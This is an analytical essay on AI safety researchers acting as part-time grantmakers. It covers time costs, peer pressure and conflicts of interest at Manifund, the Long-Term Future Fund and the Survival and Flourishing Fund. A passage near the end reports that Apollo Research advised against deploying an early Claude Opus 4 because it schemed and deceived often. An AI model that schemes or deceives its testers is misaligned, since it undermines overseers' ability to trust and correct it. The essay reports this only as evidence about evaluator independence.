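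Another remedy is to choose grantmakers who know different people. Manifund looks for regrantors in different places, subjects and kinds of organisation, and at competing AI companies. In 2023 it recruited Renan Araujo partly for his contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America. Kidd, who is Australian, has used his budget to fund a weekend training course in Australia ($14,901) and two months of office space in Sydney ($5,167). He thought he knew the country's talent better than other funders did. He was also an unpaid adviser to the organiser's group, so these applicants also had a connection to their grantmaker, but in Sydney rather than Berkeley or London.

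Neither Araujo nor Kidd is a working researcher. Alignment researchers are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. One of Hoogland's worries about his former employee's project was that people in those places would overlook work done in Australia. A funder that wants to reach people far from them will probably have to give many of its budgets to people who are not alignment researchers.

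## The research time that grantmaking takes

The time a researcher spends on grants usually comes out of something else, often research. The value of what they give up depends on how many hours they spend, which varies a great deal between arrangements, and on how much good an hour of their research does, which can only be guessed.

### Reported hours

Asya Bergal said in 2023 that managers at the Long-Term Future Fund generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and she suspected the figure was falling. The fund asked for at least five hours a week, but managers often did less. Over 50 weeks, 3 to 10 hours a week adds up to 150 to 500 hours, out of 2,000 for someone working 40 hours a week.

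Regranting takes less time. Manifund would like its regrantors to have at least five hours a month, or 60 hours a year, for meeting people, researching grants, following up and supporting grantees.

Joel Becker seems to have worked at more than twice that pace in 2023. In a reply to his retrospective, *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, someone from Manifund guessed that he had spent 64 hours, with six on each of his eight grants and one on each of 16 grants he had investigated. Becker himself estimated 59 hours over about five months, with a range of 42 to 85. His real total was higher, because his estimate was for a similar process without the extra time he had deliberately put in to enjoy the work and build skills.

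The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells its recommenders to expect 30 hours per round. A first-time recommender in the 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest, which allows about 20 seconds each. An organiser replied that recommenders had to skim all roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50.

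Even 50 opinions are hard to fit into 30 hours. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) describes three or four meetings of three hours each, which would leave a recommender 18 to 21 hours, or less than half an hour per proposal. Mowshowitz assumed that most of his fellow recommenders had gone well over the agreed hours. In 2026 he wrote that he consistently exceeds the 30 hours, sometimes several times over.

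Recommenders also have a reason to keep working. The funders decide only at the end how much money to give based on each recommender's advice, and *SFF is very suboptimal* notes that recommenders who put in more time tend to influence more of the money. Anyone who stops at 30 hours is likely to lose influence to those who continue.

Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a higher estimate of at least 40 to 50 hours to get started, plus 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round. That makes 100 to 170 hours in the first year, depending on whether the initial work covers the first round.

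| Arrangement | Hours | Share of a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund manager | 3–10 a week | 7.5–25% |
| Manifund regrantor (Manifund's ideal) | At least 5 a month | At least 3% |
| Joel Becker's 2023 budget | 59 (42–85) over five months | 3% (2–4%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender | 30 officially, sometimes several times more | 1.5% officially, 4.5% at three times the hours |
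| Lightcone Commons evaluator | At least 100–170 in the first year | 5–8.5% |

These are all estimates, and some come from organisations trying to recruit grantmakers, which have a reason to make the job sound manageable. The detailed personal accounts come from people who were not working as researchers at the time. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Becker had not yet joined METR, and Mowshowitz is a writer.

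### The break-even point

Grantmaking is a good use of a researcher's time if

gain from better grants + benefit to their own research > hours × value of a research hour

The gain from a researcher's grantmaking is the extra good the money does compared with what it would have done under the next-best grantmaker. If the gain on a $100,000 budget is 10 percent, the researcher's grants do as much good as $110,000 would have done under that other grantmaker. To compare this gain with the research time given up, we need to value an hour of research in the same units, as the amount of ordinary grant money that would do as much good. That value can be far above or below the researcher's hourly wage.

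Manifund gave its 2025 regrantors budgets of at least $100,000 and considers 60 hours of grantmaking a year ideal. If an hour of a person's research does as much good as $200 in grants, or $400,000 a year, those 60 hours are worth $12,000, and the researcher must improve the value of a $100,000 budget by 12 percent to break even. If an hour is worth $1,000, or $2 million a year, the 60 hours are worth $60,000 and the required improvement is 60 percent. Both hourly values are illustrative.

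A researcher with good leads could plausibly reach 12 percent, for instance by finding one strong project that nobody else would have funded. Reaching 60 percent probably takes an exceptional grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* bases its appeal to donors on such grants, starting with Timaeus and Robert Long's work on AI consciousness, but a researcher deciding whether to accept a budget cannot count on finding one.

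Smaller budgets make the condition harder to meet. Manifund would like to give each person on its 2026 list $50,000 if it raises $2 million. With that budget and the same 60 hours, the required improvement over the next-best grantmaker doubles, to 24 percent for a researcher whose time is worth $200 an hour and 120 percent for one whose time is worth $1,000 an hour.

A fund manager who works the requested five hours a week spends 250 hours a year, which is worth $50,000 at $200 an hour or $250,000 at $1,000 an hour. When Bergal joined the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020, it had five managers and gave away about $1.35 million a year, or $270,000 per manager. To break even, a manager had to increase the value of that share of the grants by 19 percent at the lower rate or 93 percent at the higher one.

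The fund later granted much more money, about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Assuming ten managers shared the work equally, each would have been responsible for $910,000 and would have needed an improvement of only 5 or 27 percent. But they would have had less than three hours for each of the year's 878 applications, including any second opinion. Researchers who have to rush have less chance to use the technical judgement they were chosen for.

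In theory, the S-process offers by far the best return on a researcher's time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended more than $5 million per recommender on average. A recommender who spent 100 hours, valued at $1,000 each, would have to improve the use of that money by only 2 percent to justify the time. However, several recommenders often like the same project, so it would receive much of the money even if one of them were absent. In 2024 Mowshowitz thought that about $1 million depended on his decisions alone, which raises the required improvement to 10 percent, still lower than for most regrantors.

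### Larger budgets for the same work

Investigating a project takes about as long for a $5,000 grant as for a $50,000 one, so giving the researcher more money to grant is one way to justify the hours. Becker wrote in the comments on *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he would have been happy to give roughly another $150,000 to the projects he had already chosen, without further thought. At $200 an hour, his 59 hours had to make the $51,000 he gave away do 23 percent more good to be worthwhile. With $201,000, 6 percent would have been enough.

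The average improvement probably falls as the budget grows. Becker felt that his own returns dropped sharply after about $10,000. His best grant by far was the one to Long, which he had wanted to make from the first day. After that, he said, anyone backing him was betting on his taste rather than his private knowledge. He also doubted that other regrantors had $200,000 to $500,000 a year of productive grants to make, though Manifund thought most of those with $50,000 budgets did. A researcher with one excellent lead may need only enough money to fund it.

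### Benefits to the researcher's own work

The break-even condition also includes what grantmakers learn. Bergal found that reading the fund's applications showed her what people wanted to work on, which helped in her main job at Open Philanthropy. But that job was also grantmaking, so her experience is weak evidence about the benefit to research.

A researcher might learn from an application that another group is already running the experiment they had planned. If this saved a week of work, it would make up for two-thirds of the 60 hours spent on grantmaking. Researchers who mentor newcomers and comment on drafts can make grants in the least time, but they hear much of this news anyway, so they are likely to learn the least from grantmaking.

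### What an hour count misses

Some grantmaking hours do not displace research. Becker called regranting a "time-suck" but loved it, and said he would otherwise have spent the time reading posts that had no bearing on any decision. If only half of a researcher's 60 hours displace research, the required improvement on a $100,000 budget falls from 12 to 6 percent, or from 60 to 30 percent.

Interruptions increase the research time that grantmaking takes. In the 2026 round, Mowshowitz found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedures had him doing many things in small chunks of time, which used up much of the time he was supposed to spend. If a researcher does 60 hours of grantmaking in half-hour pieces and needs 15 minutes after each to get back into a proof or code, the grantmaking takes 90 hours of research time, and the required improvement rises to 18 or 90 percent.

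Applicants' deadlines make it harder for grantmakers to choose when to work on grants. Before the Long-Term Future Fund dropped its fixed rounds, its managers could plan around a few busy weeks. Afterwards they had to work steadier hours and keep track of a separate deadline for each applicant. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. More people applied to the fund, and each decision became harder because there was less money elsewhere. A researcher with a paper due that month couldn't have postponed the extra work without making applicants wait, and many applicants did wait.

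Part-time managers also take up other people's time. Bergal assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion when only one manager had looked at a proposal. She found that the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been with the fund. A researcher who joined for only a year could therefore take up many hours of the chair's time, which the researcher's own count would not include.

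The work continues after the money is paid out, because grantees come back for advice, introductions and further funding. Someone who makes ten grants a year could have thirty grantees by the end of the third year, even if their budget stays the same.

Recommenders can also find it hard to stop thinking about the next decision. Mowshowitz points out that a recommender may direct as much money as they will earn in their whole life, in a task meant to take 30 hours. With so much at stake, one more phone call or paper nearly always seems worthwhile, and he says he could now always be working on grants.

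### Making grants in less time

A researcher saves the most time by funding people they already know through their work. Suppose Neel Nanda needed two hours to decide on and write up his $19,200 grant to a project from his own MATS group. If his time is worth $200 an hour, the grant would need to be only 2 percent better than the alternative to justify that time, or 10 percent better if his time is worth $1,000 an hour. The weeks he spent supervising the trainees do not count as time spent on the grant, because he would have supervised them anyway. This is why Manifund thinks even quite busy people can be great regrantors if their day job brings them good opportunities.

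Grantmakers can also leave projects to people who can evaluate them with less work. Becker passed over several projects that excited him, including Lawrence Chan's alignment research, because he thought other funders were better placed to evaluate them. Grantmakers with more expertise funded all of these projects.

That is possible because regrantors choose which proposals to look at, whereas a fund manager has to help answer everyone who applies. Bergal thought this difference helped explain why Adam Gleave had left the Long-Term Future Fund but later accepted a Manifund budget. The drawback is that busy regrantors don't have to make any grants. In 2023 someone at Manifund reportedly said it was easy to find volunteers but harder to get them to give the money away. One commenter suggested that regrantors with $100,000 budgets should put down a $2,000 deposit and get it back after giving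 away half the money. A regrantor replied that the delays came from having to seek out grants.

Lightcone Commons has tried to bring some of this freedom to a process with open applications. Its screening team first reads and tags every application, and evaluators may ignore those outside their area, as Mowshowitz planned to do. An interpretability researcher could then read a dozen proposals closely instead of skimming hundreds.

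AI systems can also take over some of the reading. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators AI tools and a generous allowance for using them. After the 2024 round, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's model Claude had helped, but only to a limited extent. By 2026 he thought better tools, including AI, helped a lot, but there were so many more applications that he still felt very short of time.

Summaries may save less time for a researcher than for a generalist. *SFF is very suboptimal* is a recommender's account of reading no application in full and often seeing other recommenders rely on AI summaries. The recommender would have preferred shorter applications that people actually read. A grantmaker can learn from a summary who is applying, how much they want and what they plan to do. But the summary may well omit the detail that would have shown a specialist that the experiment can't work, and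 the main reason to ask a specialist is that they notice such details.

### Paying evaluators

At Lightcone Commons' usual 2 percent fee, an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. If the fifteen evaluators had directed equal shares of the roughly $20 million originally expected in the first round, each would have directed about $1.3 million and earned about $27,000. That is roughly $330 to $440 an hour for the minimum of 60 to 80 hours, which covers the initial work and the first round. The hourly rate would be higher in a larger round. It would be lower if funders chose projects themselves, if the money came from large funders, who pay reduced fees, or if evaluators worked longer than the minimum, as many do.

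Payment makes the role more attractive, but it makes up for the lost research hours only if the researcher uses the money to buy research time, for example by hiring an assistant. Funders also pay the fee on top of the grants, so an evaluator's advice has to improve the grants by another 2 percent to cover it.

The fee depends on how much money funders give on an evaluator's advice, not on how long the evaluator works or how well the grants turn out. That rewards evaluators for persuading funders, which is useful only to the extent that funders can recognise good advice. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers when the programme began in 2023. Austin Chen said at the time that it was hard to decide whether to pay people by the hour, by the grant or by a percentage. He suspected that paying regrantors had created bad incentives at the FTX Future Fund, an earlier programme financed by FTX's founders.

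### Should people doing good research take the role?

Bergal had trouble hiring fund managers, especially in technical alignment, because people wanted to focus on their own work. She admitted that she had not been very good at persuading them, because she was "not sold" on the idea that people doing good direct work should take on the extra responsibility. Others at the fund disagreed with her.

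Becker gave little weight to the worry that grantmaking takes the best regrantors away from other valuable work, or to the general difficulty of making grants part-time. But he was judging from a small budget and eight grants he had picked himself, whereas Bergal was thinking of people who had to find time for a fund's applications every week.

Mowshowitz combines the two roles for a different reason. He believes funders trust him to evaluate projects because he spends most of his time trying to understand things and sharing what he learns. If he focused on maximising his influence over grants instead, he would lose what made his advice useful. The same could be true of researchers, whose knowledge of current methods comes from using them. This is a reason to ask researchers for advice, but also to limit how much of their time it takes.

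Hubinger and Gleave, who led or did alignment research, made choices that fit this view. Both joined the Long-Term Future Fund as permanent managers and later left. They also took budgets at Manifund, where they could make a few grants when they found something good. Their choices show which arrangement suited them, but not which did more good.

Bergal was fairly confident that hiring weaker managers would lead to worse grants. In her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent proposals or missed a serious problem. She often could not tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. The fund therefore needed people with good judgement, but she was reluctant to ask for their time.

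The break-even figures support her doubt about the standing role, at least for very productive researchers. A manager in the 2020 fund whose time was worth $1,000 an hour would have had to nearly double the value of their share of the grants to break even. The figures are a much weaker objection to a mentor spending two hours funding a trainee whose work they already know.

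## Judging peers in a small field

In an open call, a grantmaker turns down far more people than they fund. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, an initiative it hosts, funded 33 of 581 applications in its 2026 round. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which funds work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. A researcher who decided such a round would already know some of the rejected applicants and would meet others later.

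A researcher who makes grants part-time may turn down people who later affect their career. An applicant whose experiment the researcher called uninformative may later review the researcher's paper, interview them for a job or be the best person to work with on a new project. If the researcher's own group relies on donations, the applicant may one day judge its application. Full-time grantmakers offend people too, but the people they turn down rarely have much say over their careers.

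Judging peers can make grantmaking unpleasant for the researcher, make colleagues less honest with them, and change which projects get money. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a researcher who isn't distressed by refusing people may still find that colleagues have stopped criticising their ideas.

### Refusing people you know

Linch Zhang wrote about the discomfort of judging peers in 2022, a few months after he became a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. His main job was at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and most of his grants were in forecasting. When he rejected a proposal after serious consideration, it was usually because the applicant seemed not competent enough or unsuited to that project. Telling a colleague that you doubt they could run their experiment is harder than telling them that someone has already run it.

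Zhang enjoyed giving feedback but disliked the power that came with the money. He thought grantees were wrong to feel grateful to him, since the money wasn't his, and he did not want grants to become favours that people returned. He also tried not to become too friendly with grantees, so that he would not have to recuse himself from later decisions about them.

A professional grantmaker can keep a distance from grantees more easily than a working researcher can, because the researcher's grantees are also possible co-authors. Keeping a distance would also cut the researcher off from the drafts and office conversations that made them useful as a grantmaker.

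### What colleagues stop telling a grantmaker

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks wise new donors will worry about losing normal friendships and conversations if they look for projects to fund. He has a similar worry about evaluators, including himself. The role could damage what he calls his epistemic environment, roughly the people and conversations through which he finds out what is true.

Researchers who make grants need colleagues to tell them that a surprising result looks like a bug, or that a method failed when someone else tried it. A colleague who hopes for a grant has a reason to praise the result and keep quiet about the failure. Applicants may also defer too much. Zhang warned that quick feedback can do harm if people change their plans just because it comes from a funder.

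Mowshowitz reported that his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not done this damage, and that he had become less worried about it but would stay on the lookout. His report is reassuring, but he might not notice the damage, since he is the person a flatterer would most want to fool.

The S-process may also have protected him. Zach Stein-Perlman, the recommender who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, found that even recommenders had little idea how much any applicant would receive. Flattering one of twelve recommenders is therefore a poor way to get money. A regrantor who can approve a grant alone is a better target, but an established researcher has little to gain from $7,900, the median size of Neel Nanda's grants. A trainee has more to gain, but would want to please their mentor even without the prospect of a grant.

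People also hold back criticism of funders. One commenter told Stein-Perlman that his post had done real damage to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's reputation, and asked whether a private note would have been better. Another could not recall a grantmaker publicly explaining why their own foundation was doing a poor job. Stein-Perlman felt bad about adding to the criticism, and he did not name the fellow recommenders he considered bad choices. One recommender from the same round endorsed the post despite suspecting that an unflattering example was about them. But they were keeping their own main concern private because the fund had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September.

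Applicants have more to lose than these critics, who were evaluators. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the fund withdrew a grant recommendation to the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements that the fund called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Whether or not that was justified, other applicants now know that public remarks can cost them money. Stein-Perlman's criticism did not shut him out of grantmaking, since he was an evaluator at Lightcone Commons by November. But he had written that he expected Lightcone Commons to be much better than the fund he was criticising, so his criticism was unlikely to count against him there.

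### Decisions made with the reaction in mind

A grantmaker who dreads the reaction to a rejection may approve a weak project, or give a small sum instead of a clear no. Suppose a regrantor with $100,000 gives a colleague $8,000 out of embarrassment, and the money does half as much good as it would have done elsewhere. The loss is equivalent to $4,000, or 4 percent of the budget. That is a third of the 12 percent gain needed to justify 60 hours of work at $200 an hour.

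Fear can also make grantmakers too harsh. They may reject a friend's good project so they don't look biased, or avoid a controversial applicant so people don't associate the two of them. After his first round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, Mowshowitz listed questions he thought recommenders asked about each applicant, including whether anything felt uncomfortable and whether it was all right to be associated with the applicant. Most people in a small field have heard vague doubts about most of the others, and he wrote that even a vague sentence of doubt about someone's competence could badly hurt their chances, which made recommenders avoid risks.

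It is hard to tell how often either happens. The medical-school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues gives no evidence on this, because its evaluators were anonymous and had no reason to fear anyone's reaction.

The pressure is greatest when the grantmaker has to answer applicants, as managers at the Long-Term Future Fund did. When a regrantor ignores a public proposal, the applicant can't tell whether the regrantor rejected it or never read it. In the S-process, one person's low rating doesn't stop others from supporting the project. Researchers can therefore avoid most open refusals in both arrangements, though applicants may wait a long time to learn that nobody is interested.

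### People who both give and receive grants

Many grantmakers in AI safety also need grants. In its 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors, Manifund describes Ethan Perez as both a grantee and a regrantor. A separate section lists founders and successful grantees, including Jesse Hoogland, Robert Long and Joseph Bloom. Manifund thinks such people are often good at recognising other founders and know many promising people, but it mentions that they are busy.

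Part-time grantmakers may also have to judge each other's applications, and can then trade favours without agreeing to. If a researcher expects a colleague to assess their application next year, approving the colleague's project this year is an easy favour, because a donor pays for it. When two groups compete for the same donors, their members are instead tempted to reject each other's projects.

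The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the fund's recommenders. The fund recommended $1.607 million for their institute in the same round. It had divided its recommenders into three tracks, and Bourgon and Soares were two of the six people on the Main Track. That track recommended only $46,000 of the institute's total, while the three people on the Freedom Track recommended $1.561 million.

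This is roughly what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares stayed out of the decision. The fund's rules, as Mowshowitz described them in 2021, required this of recommenders with a conflict of interest. But the other recommenders still had to judge the value of their colleagues' organisation while discussing other applicants with those same colleagues.

### The 2026 advisory panel

In 2026 the fund also asked organisations in the field for their opinions on proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the fund, can decline to facilitate a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company wanted outside advice on grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. It invited organisations that it trusted and had already worked with or recommended for funding.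 It asked the nine that took part to review 30 to 35 grants and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, with any comments.

Only four of the nine agreed to let the company name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. A year earlier, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $919,000 for FAR.AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, so organisations that had recently benefited from the fund were advising on who else should receive its money.

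In early messages, the company told recommenders and speculation grantors that the panel would vote on grants and could approve or veto them. It later corrected this, saying that the panel's opinions were not binding and that the panel had no formal role in the S-process. The company blamed internal confusion, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. In an update that Manifund quotes, Ashkie also wrote that the way the company ran the round had caused delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company did not facilitate some of the grants that evaluators had recommended.

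An organisation with a veto would be answerable for a peer's lost grant. An adviser can point out a danger and leave the decision to someone else, which probably makes it easier to be frank. But an adviser's negative opinion may still cause a grant to be rejected, and an applicant who doesn't know about the opinion cannot reply to it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually tells recommenders and speculation grantors how many of the organisations' opinions were positive and how many were negative. Only the company's staff and the funders can see each organisation's answers. This protects the organisations from angry peers, but the funders may later decide on those organisations' own grants. An organisation that knows a funder's favourite projects therefore has a reason to go easy on them.

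### Remedies and their costs

Grantmakers can protect themselves by staying anonymous. Six of the twelve recommenders agreed to be named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Nine of twelve agreed in 2025 and ten of twelve in 2026. Different people serve each year, so the increase does not show that recommenders have become less afraid of how people will react.

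An anonymous evaluator can turn down a peer without ever having to discuss it, but outsiders cannot check whether the evaluator has ties to the people who received money. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small field. The fund publishes the amount that each track recommended, and two of the three people on the 2025 Freedom Track were named, so an applicant can narrow down who supported them. Anonymous evaluators also reveal who they are to any applicant they interview. Mowshowitz, who has let the fund name him, said in 2021 that he was sad some of his fellow recommenders had chosen to stay anonymous.

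Grantmakers can also give little explanation when they reject someone. Zhang concluded that detailed feedback is rarely worth the time, since changing someone's plans usually takes several conversations and seldom turns a rejected project into an excellent one. A short refusal spares both people an awkward exchange, but it leaves applicants guessing at the reason. Zhang often heard that the Long-Term Future Fund did not support a certain cause or place, when usually its managers had just not found a suitable applicant there yet. Such rumours can discourage suitable people from applying. Saying little is harder for a working researcher, who may share an office with the applicant.

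When several people decide together, none of them has to take all the blame, but colleagues who share a reputation may also protect each other. Oliver Habryka has argued that this is why people at a foundation tend to show their donor a united front. Evaluators in the S-process compete for the funders' trust, so they have less reason to hide their disagreements. But they can read each other's notes, and someone who writes bluntly about an applicant may wonder whether another evaluator is the applicant's friend.

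A researcher could instead give private advice to a full-time grantmaker, who makes the decision and sends any refusal. The researcher would have less to fear from the applicant. But if the grantmaker also funds the researcher's own group, the researcher has the same reason to please the grantmaker as an organisation on the advisory panel does.

Published reasons make it harder to disguise a favour as a good grant, because other researchers can see whether the argument is sound. Manifund publishes them only for grants its regrantors make, which spares rejected applicants embarrassment but hides any unfair refusals. A researcher may write more gently about a colleague in public than in private. Evan Hubinger did publish his doubts about David Reber's project, but he was giving Reber the money, which must have made the doubts easier for Reber to read. The Long-Term Future Fund was once known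 for publishing such reasoning at length. By 2022 Zhang thought this reputation was fading, partly because the fund had chosen to prioritise other work.

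## Grants to collaborators, students and colleagues

Researchers often know the work of their own students, co-authors and colleagues best. A grant to any of these people involves a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could sway the grantmaker's decision, whether or not it does. Having a conflict is not misconduct, so a mentor who openly funds a strong former student has done nothing wrong, even if donors would like someone else to check the decision. Hiding the tie would be misconduct, as would knowingly passing over a better applicant in return for a favour.

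### Kinds of tie

A grantmaker has a financial tie if they stand to gain money from the grant, for example because it goes to an organisation that pays them. They have a personal tie to partners, relatives, housemates and close friends, and a supervisory tie to anyone whose work they have directed. They have an employer tie if the company they work for could benefit from the grantee's work, even if they gain nothing personally.

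On 5 February 2020, Habryka (2020) published the Long-Term Future Fund managers' draft policy on ties to applicants in *Request for Feedback* and asked for comments. Under the draft, managers had to step out of a decision if the applicant was a close relative or had been their romantic partner at any time in the past year. They could vote on grants to housemates, close friends and collaborators if the fund disclosed the tie when it announced the grant. The draft defined a close friend as someone the manager had spent about four hours a month with over the past year. A collaboration counted if the project had at least $10,000 at stake or had taken more than 50 hours.

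The Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting a separate rule that would bar managers from proposing or supporting grants to their own organisations, including any that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Managers could still argue against such grants. In his draft, Habryka also warned about applicants who competed with a manager's organisation, but did not mention applicants whose work the manager's employer could use.

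### Paying one's own trainees

Neel Nanda made a $19,200 grant, listed on Manifund, to his own MATS group. It paid two trainees $4,800 a month each for two months' work on a paper he had supervised. The paper was about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's traits by training on text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which MATS supported, proposes an explanation for this effect and may be the paper Nanda funded.

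Nanda explained on Manifund that MATS had not been funding the two during those months, and that he was paying them at its usual rate. He called the conflict of interest obvious but was "not too worried" about it. His defence has two stated premises and seems to need a third:

1. He does not profit financially from the grant.
2. His bar for mentoring people is noticeably higher than his bar for funding them.
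3. Paying someone who clears the bar for funding is a good use of the money.

The first premise is true as far as anyone can tell, but researchers can gain more than money. Supervisors get credit for good papers, and a convincing explanation of a well-known puzzle would improve Nanda's reputation and help him attract strong trainees.

The second premise is believable, because mentoring takes hours every week and a grant may take only a few hours in total. His choice to mentor the two trainees is good evidence that they were capable, but weaker evidence that they needed the money more than other people did. Suppose the paper was worth 100 points and had a 20 percent chance of never being finished without the grant. The grant then added 20 points on average. Funding a stranger's weaker project, worth 50 points but with an 80 percent chance of not happening otherwise, would have added 40.

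Nanda's note also reads as if the trainees had already done the work. If so, the grant could have affected whether the paper got written only if they had expected to be paid. Paying them may still have been fair, and trainees who can count on pay between programmes are more likely to stay in research. But Nanda instead cited the quality of the paper and the value of basic research on language models.

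In Nanda's favour, nobody else knew the work as well as he did. Another funder would probably have asked for his opinion and followed it, so sending the trainees elsewhere might have added delay but little independent judgement. He also used the MATS rate, so he did not have to decide how generous to be to his own trainees.

A second grantmaker who knew the work no better than Nanda could still have asked what else the money could do, which his defence doesn't address. His open explanation seems enough for a grant that makes up about 3 percent of what he has given away. It would also have met the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy, which would have let a manager in his position vote as long as the fund disclosed the tie. The same defence would be much weaker from a regrantor who spent most of a budget on papers they had supervised.

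### Anthropic employees and Apollo Research

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who both worked at Anthropic, agreed to give $300,000 in total from their Manifund budgets to Apollo Research, a new group that planned to test AI models for deception. According to the comments on Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Hubinger gave $100,000 and Hume gave the larger share because he was more excited about Apollo relative to other possible grants. The money came from Manifund's donors, not from Anthropic.

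Anthropic could still benefit from the grant to Apollo. One of Hume's reasons for making it was that Anthropic had used the founders' work. In a separate note on Manifund praising MATS, he wrote that Marius Hobbhahn's research there had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team before Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo. Apollo also planned to test models at the major AI companies and thought this might become a profitable business, which made Anthropic a possible customer.

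Under conflicts of interest, Hubinger mentioned only that he had mentored Hobbhahn at MATS, and Hume listed none. A donor could easily have found the tie to their employer, Anthropic, because both men's Manifund profiles name it and Hume's reasons for the grant also make the connection clear. But neither man presented the tie as something that might affect his judgement.

When Hubinger weighed Apollo against companies like his own, he worried that a small group would struggle to get access to the most advanced models and might draw people away from safety jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's interests therefore did not all favour funding Apollo, which could have competed with it for staff.

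Larger funders had also supported Apollo. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Apollo had about $500,000 in speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Neither funder is fully independent of Anthropic, because their main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. The two Anthropic employees provided roughly an eighth of Apollo's known early money. Marcus Abramovitch also contributed and thought Apollo would be "very hard to beat".

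Apollo later tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for signs of sabotage under a contract with Anthropic, according to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. Apollo advised against deploying that version because it schemed and deceived so often, as *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version* reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the safety tests done before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

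Nothing in this verdict suggests that the 2023 grants made Apollo lenient, although one harsh report can't rule out some influence. The contract probably gave Apollo a stronger reason to please Anthropic than the grants did, since Anthropic could decide whether to order more tests. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes a commenter who found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version.

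Apollo's independence in 2025 also doesn't show whether Hubinger and Hume were biased in 2023. Testing for bias would require comparing how often Anthropic employees and similar grantmakers elsewhere fund groups that are useful to Anthropic, and two people's grants are too few for that. Ruling out everyone with an employer tie would exclude good grantmakers, because Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies.

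### Disclosing a tie

Disclosure takes a few minutes and lets donors look more closely at the grants that need it. Kidd's disclosures are often detailed. When he helped pay for a study of the impact of AI safety organisations, he disclosed that he ran one such organisation, sat on the board of another and advised several more. He added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of the projects he had funded, many of them in AI safety. These interests gave him several reasons to want a flattering study, and he asked its author to publish the main results in a database where others could spot discrepancies.

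Listing a grantmaker's ties doesn't remove any bias, and donors still have to guess how far to discount the grantmaker's opinion. Kidd's request for open results was more useful here because it gave outsiders something to check.

Disclosure does more harm when a relationship is private. The 2020 draft would have required the Long-Term Future Fund to publish some past relationships between managers and grantees. One commenter warned that people might not apply if their personal lives could become public. Recusal avoids this problem, since the fund did not generally publish recusals or the reasons for them. Supervising someone's paper is usually public already, so disclosure suits mentors better than former partners.

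Habryka noted that Open Philanthropy had stopped disclosing most conflicts of interest because disclosure had large drawbacks. Another commenter replied that this made them trust the foundation less, and that the practice was a poor model for a fund that relies on donations from the public. A foundation's main donors can ask its staff for private details, but someone who gives a few hundred dollars to a shared fund can see only what the fund publishes.

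### Recusal and the informed vote

By 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund had an informal procedure for conflicts of interest. Its managers recorded their votes in a spreadsheet with a row for each application. If a manager had a possible conflict, that manager or a colleague who suspected it described it in a comment on the row. The other managers then decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote. According to Habryka, they had always agreed with the person's own view. Managers may have judged their own conflicts well, or their colleagues may have found it awkward to overrule them.

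Several people who commented on the 2020 draft wanted more recusals. One thought active collaboration should obviously require recusal. Another saw little downside, since the recused manager could still share information and the other managers could still approve the grant.

Habryka disagreed because, in practice, usually only one or two of the fund's managers knew enough to assess a proposal, and they were also the most likely to have ties to the applicant. When those managers recused themselves, they tended to stop arguing for the grant, and it became much less likely. He also thought that recusal punished applicants for getting to know grantmakers. He feared that if a recused manager kept advising the others, their votes would mostly reflect their trust in that manager's expertise, which would make it harder to see who had really made the decision.

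Suppose five managers score a $40,000 request from 0 to 10, and the fund approves anything with an average of at least 6. The proposal is in an area that only one of them, Dana, understands, and she has supervised the applicant for three months. Her four colleagues can't tell whether it is any good, so they each give it a 5. Dana gives it a 10, which brings the average to 6, and the fund approves the grant.

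| | Dana votes | Dana is recused | Dana's vote counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four colleagues give 5 | 6.0, approved | 5.0, rejected | 5.6, rejected |
| One colleague checks references and gives 8 | 6.6, approved | 5.8, rejected | 6.2, approved |

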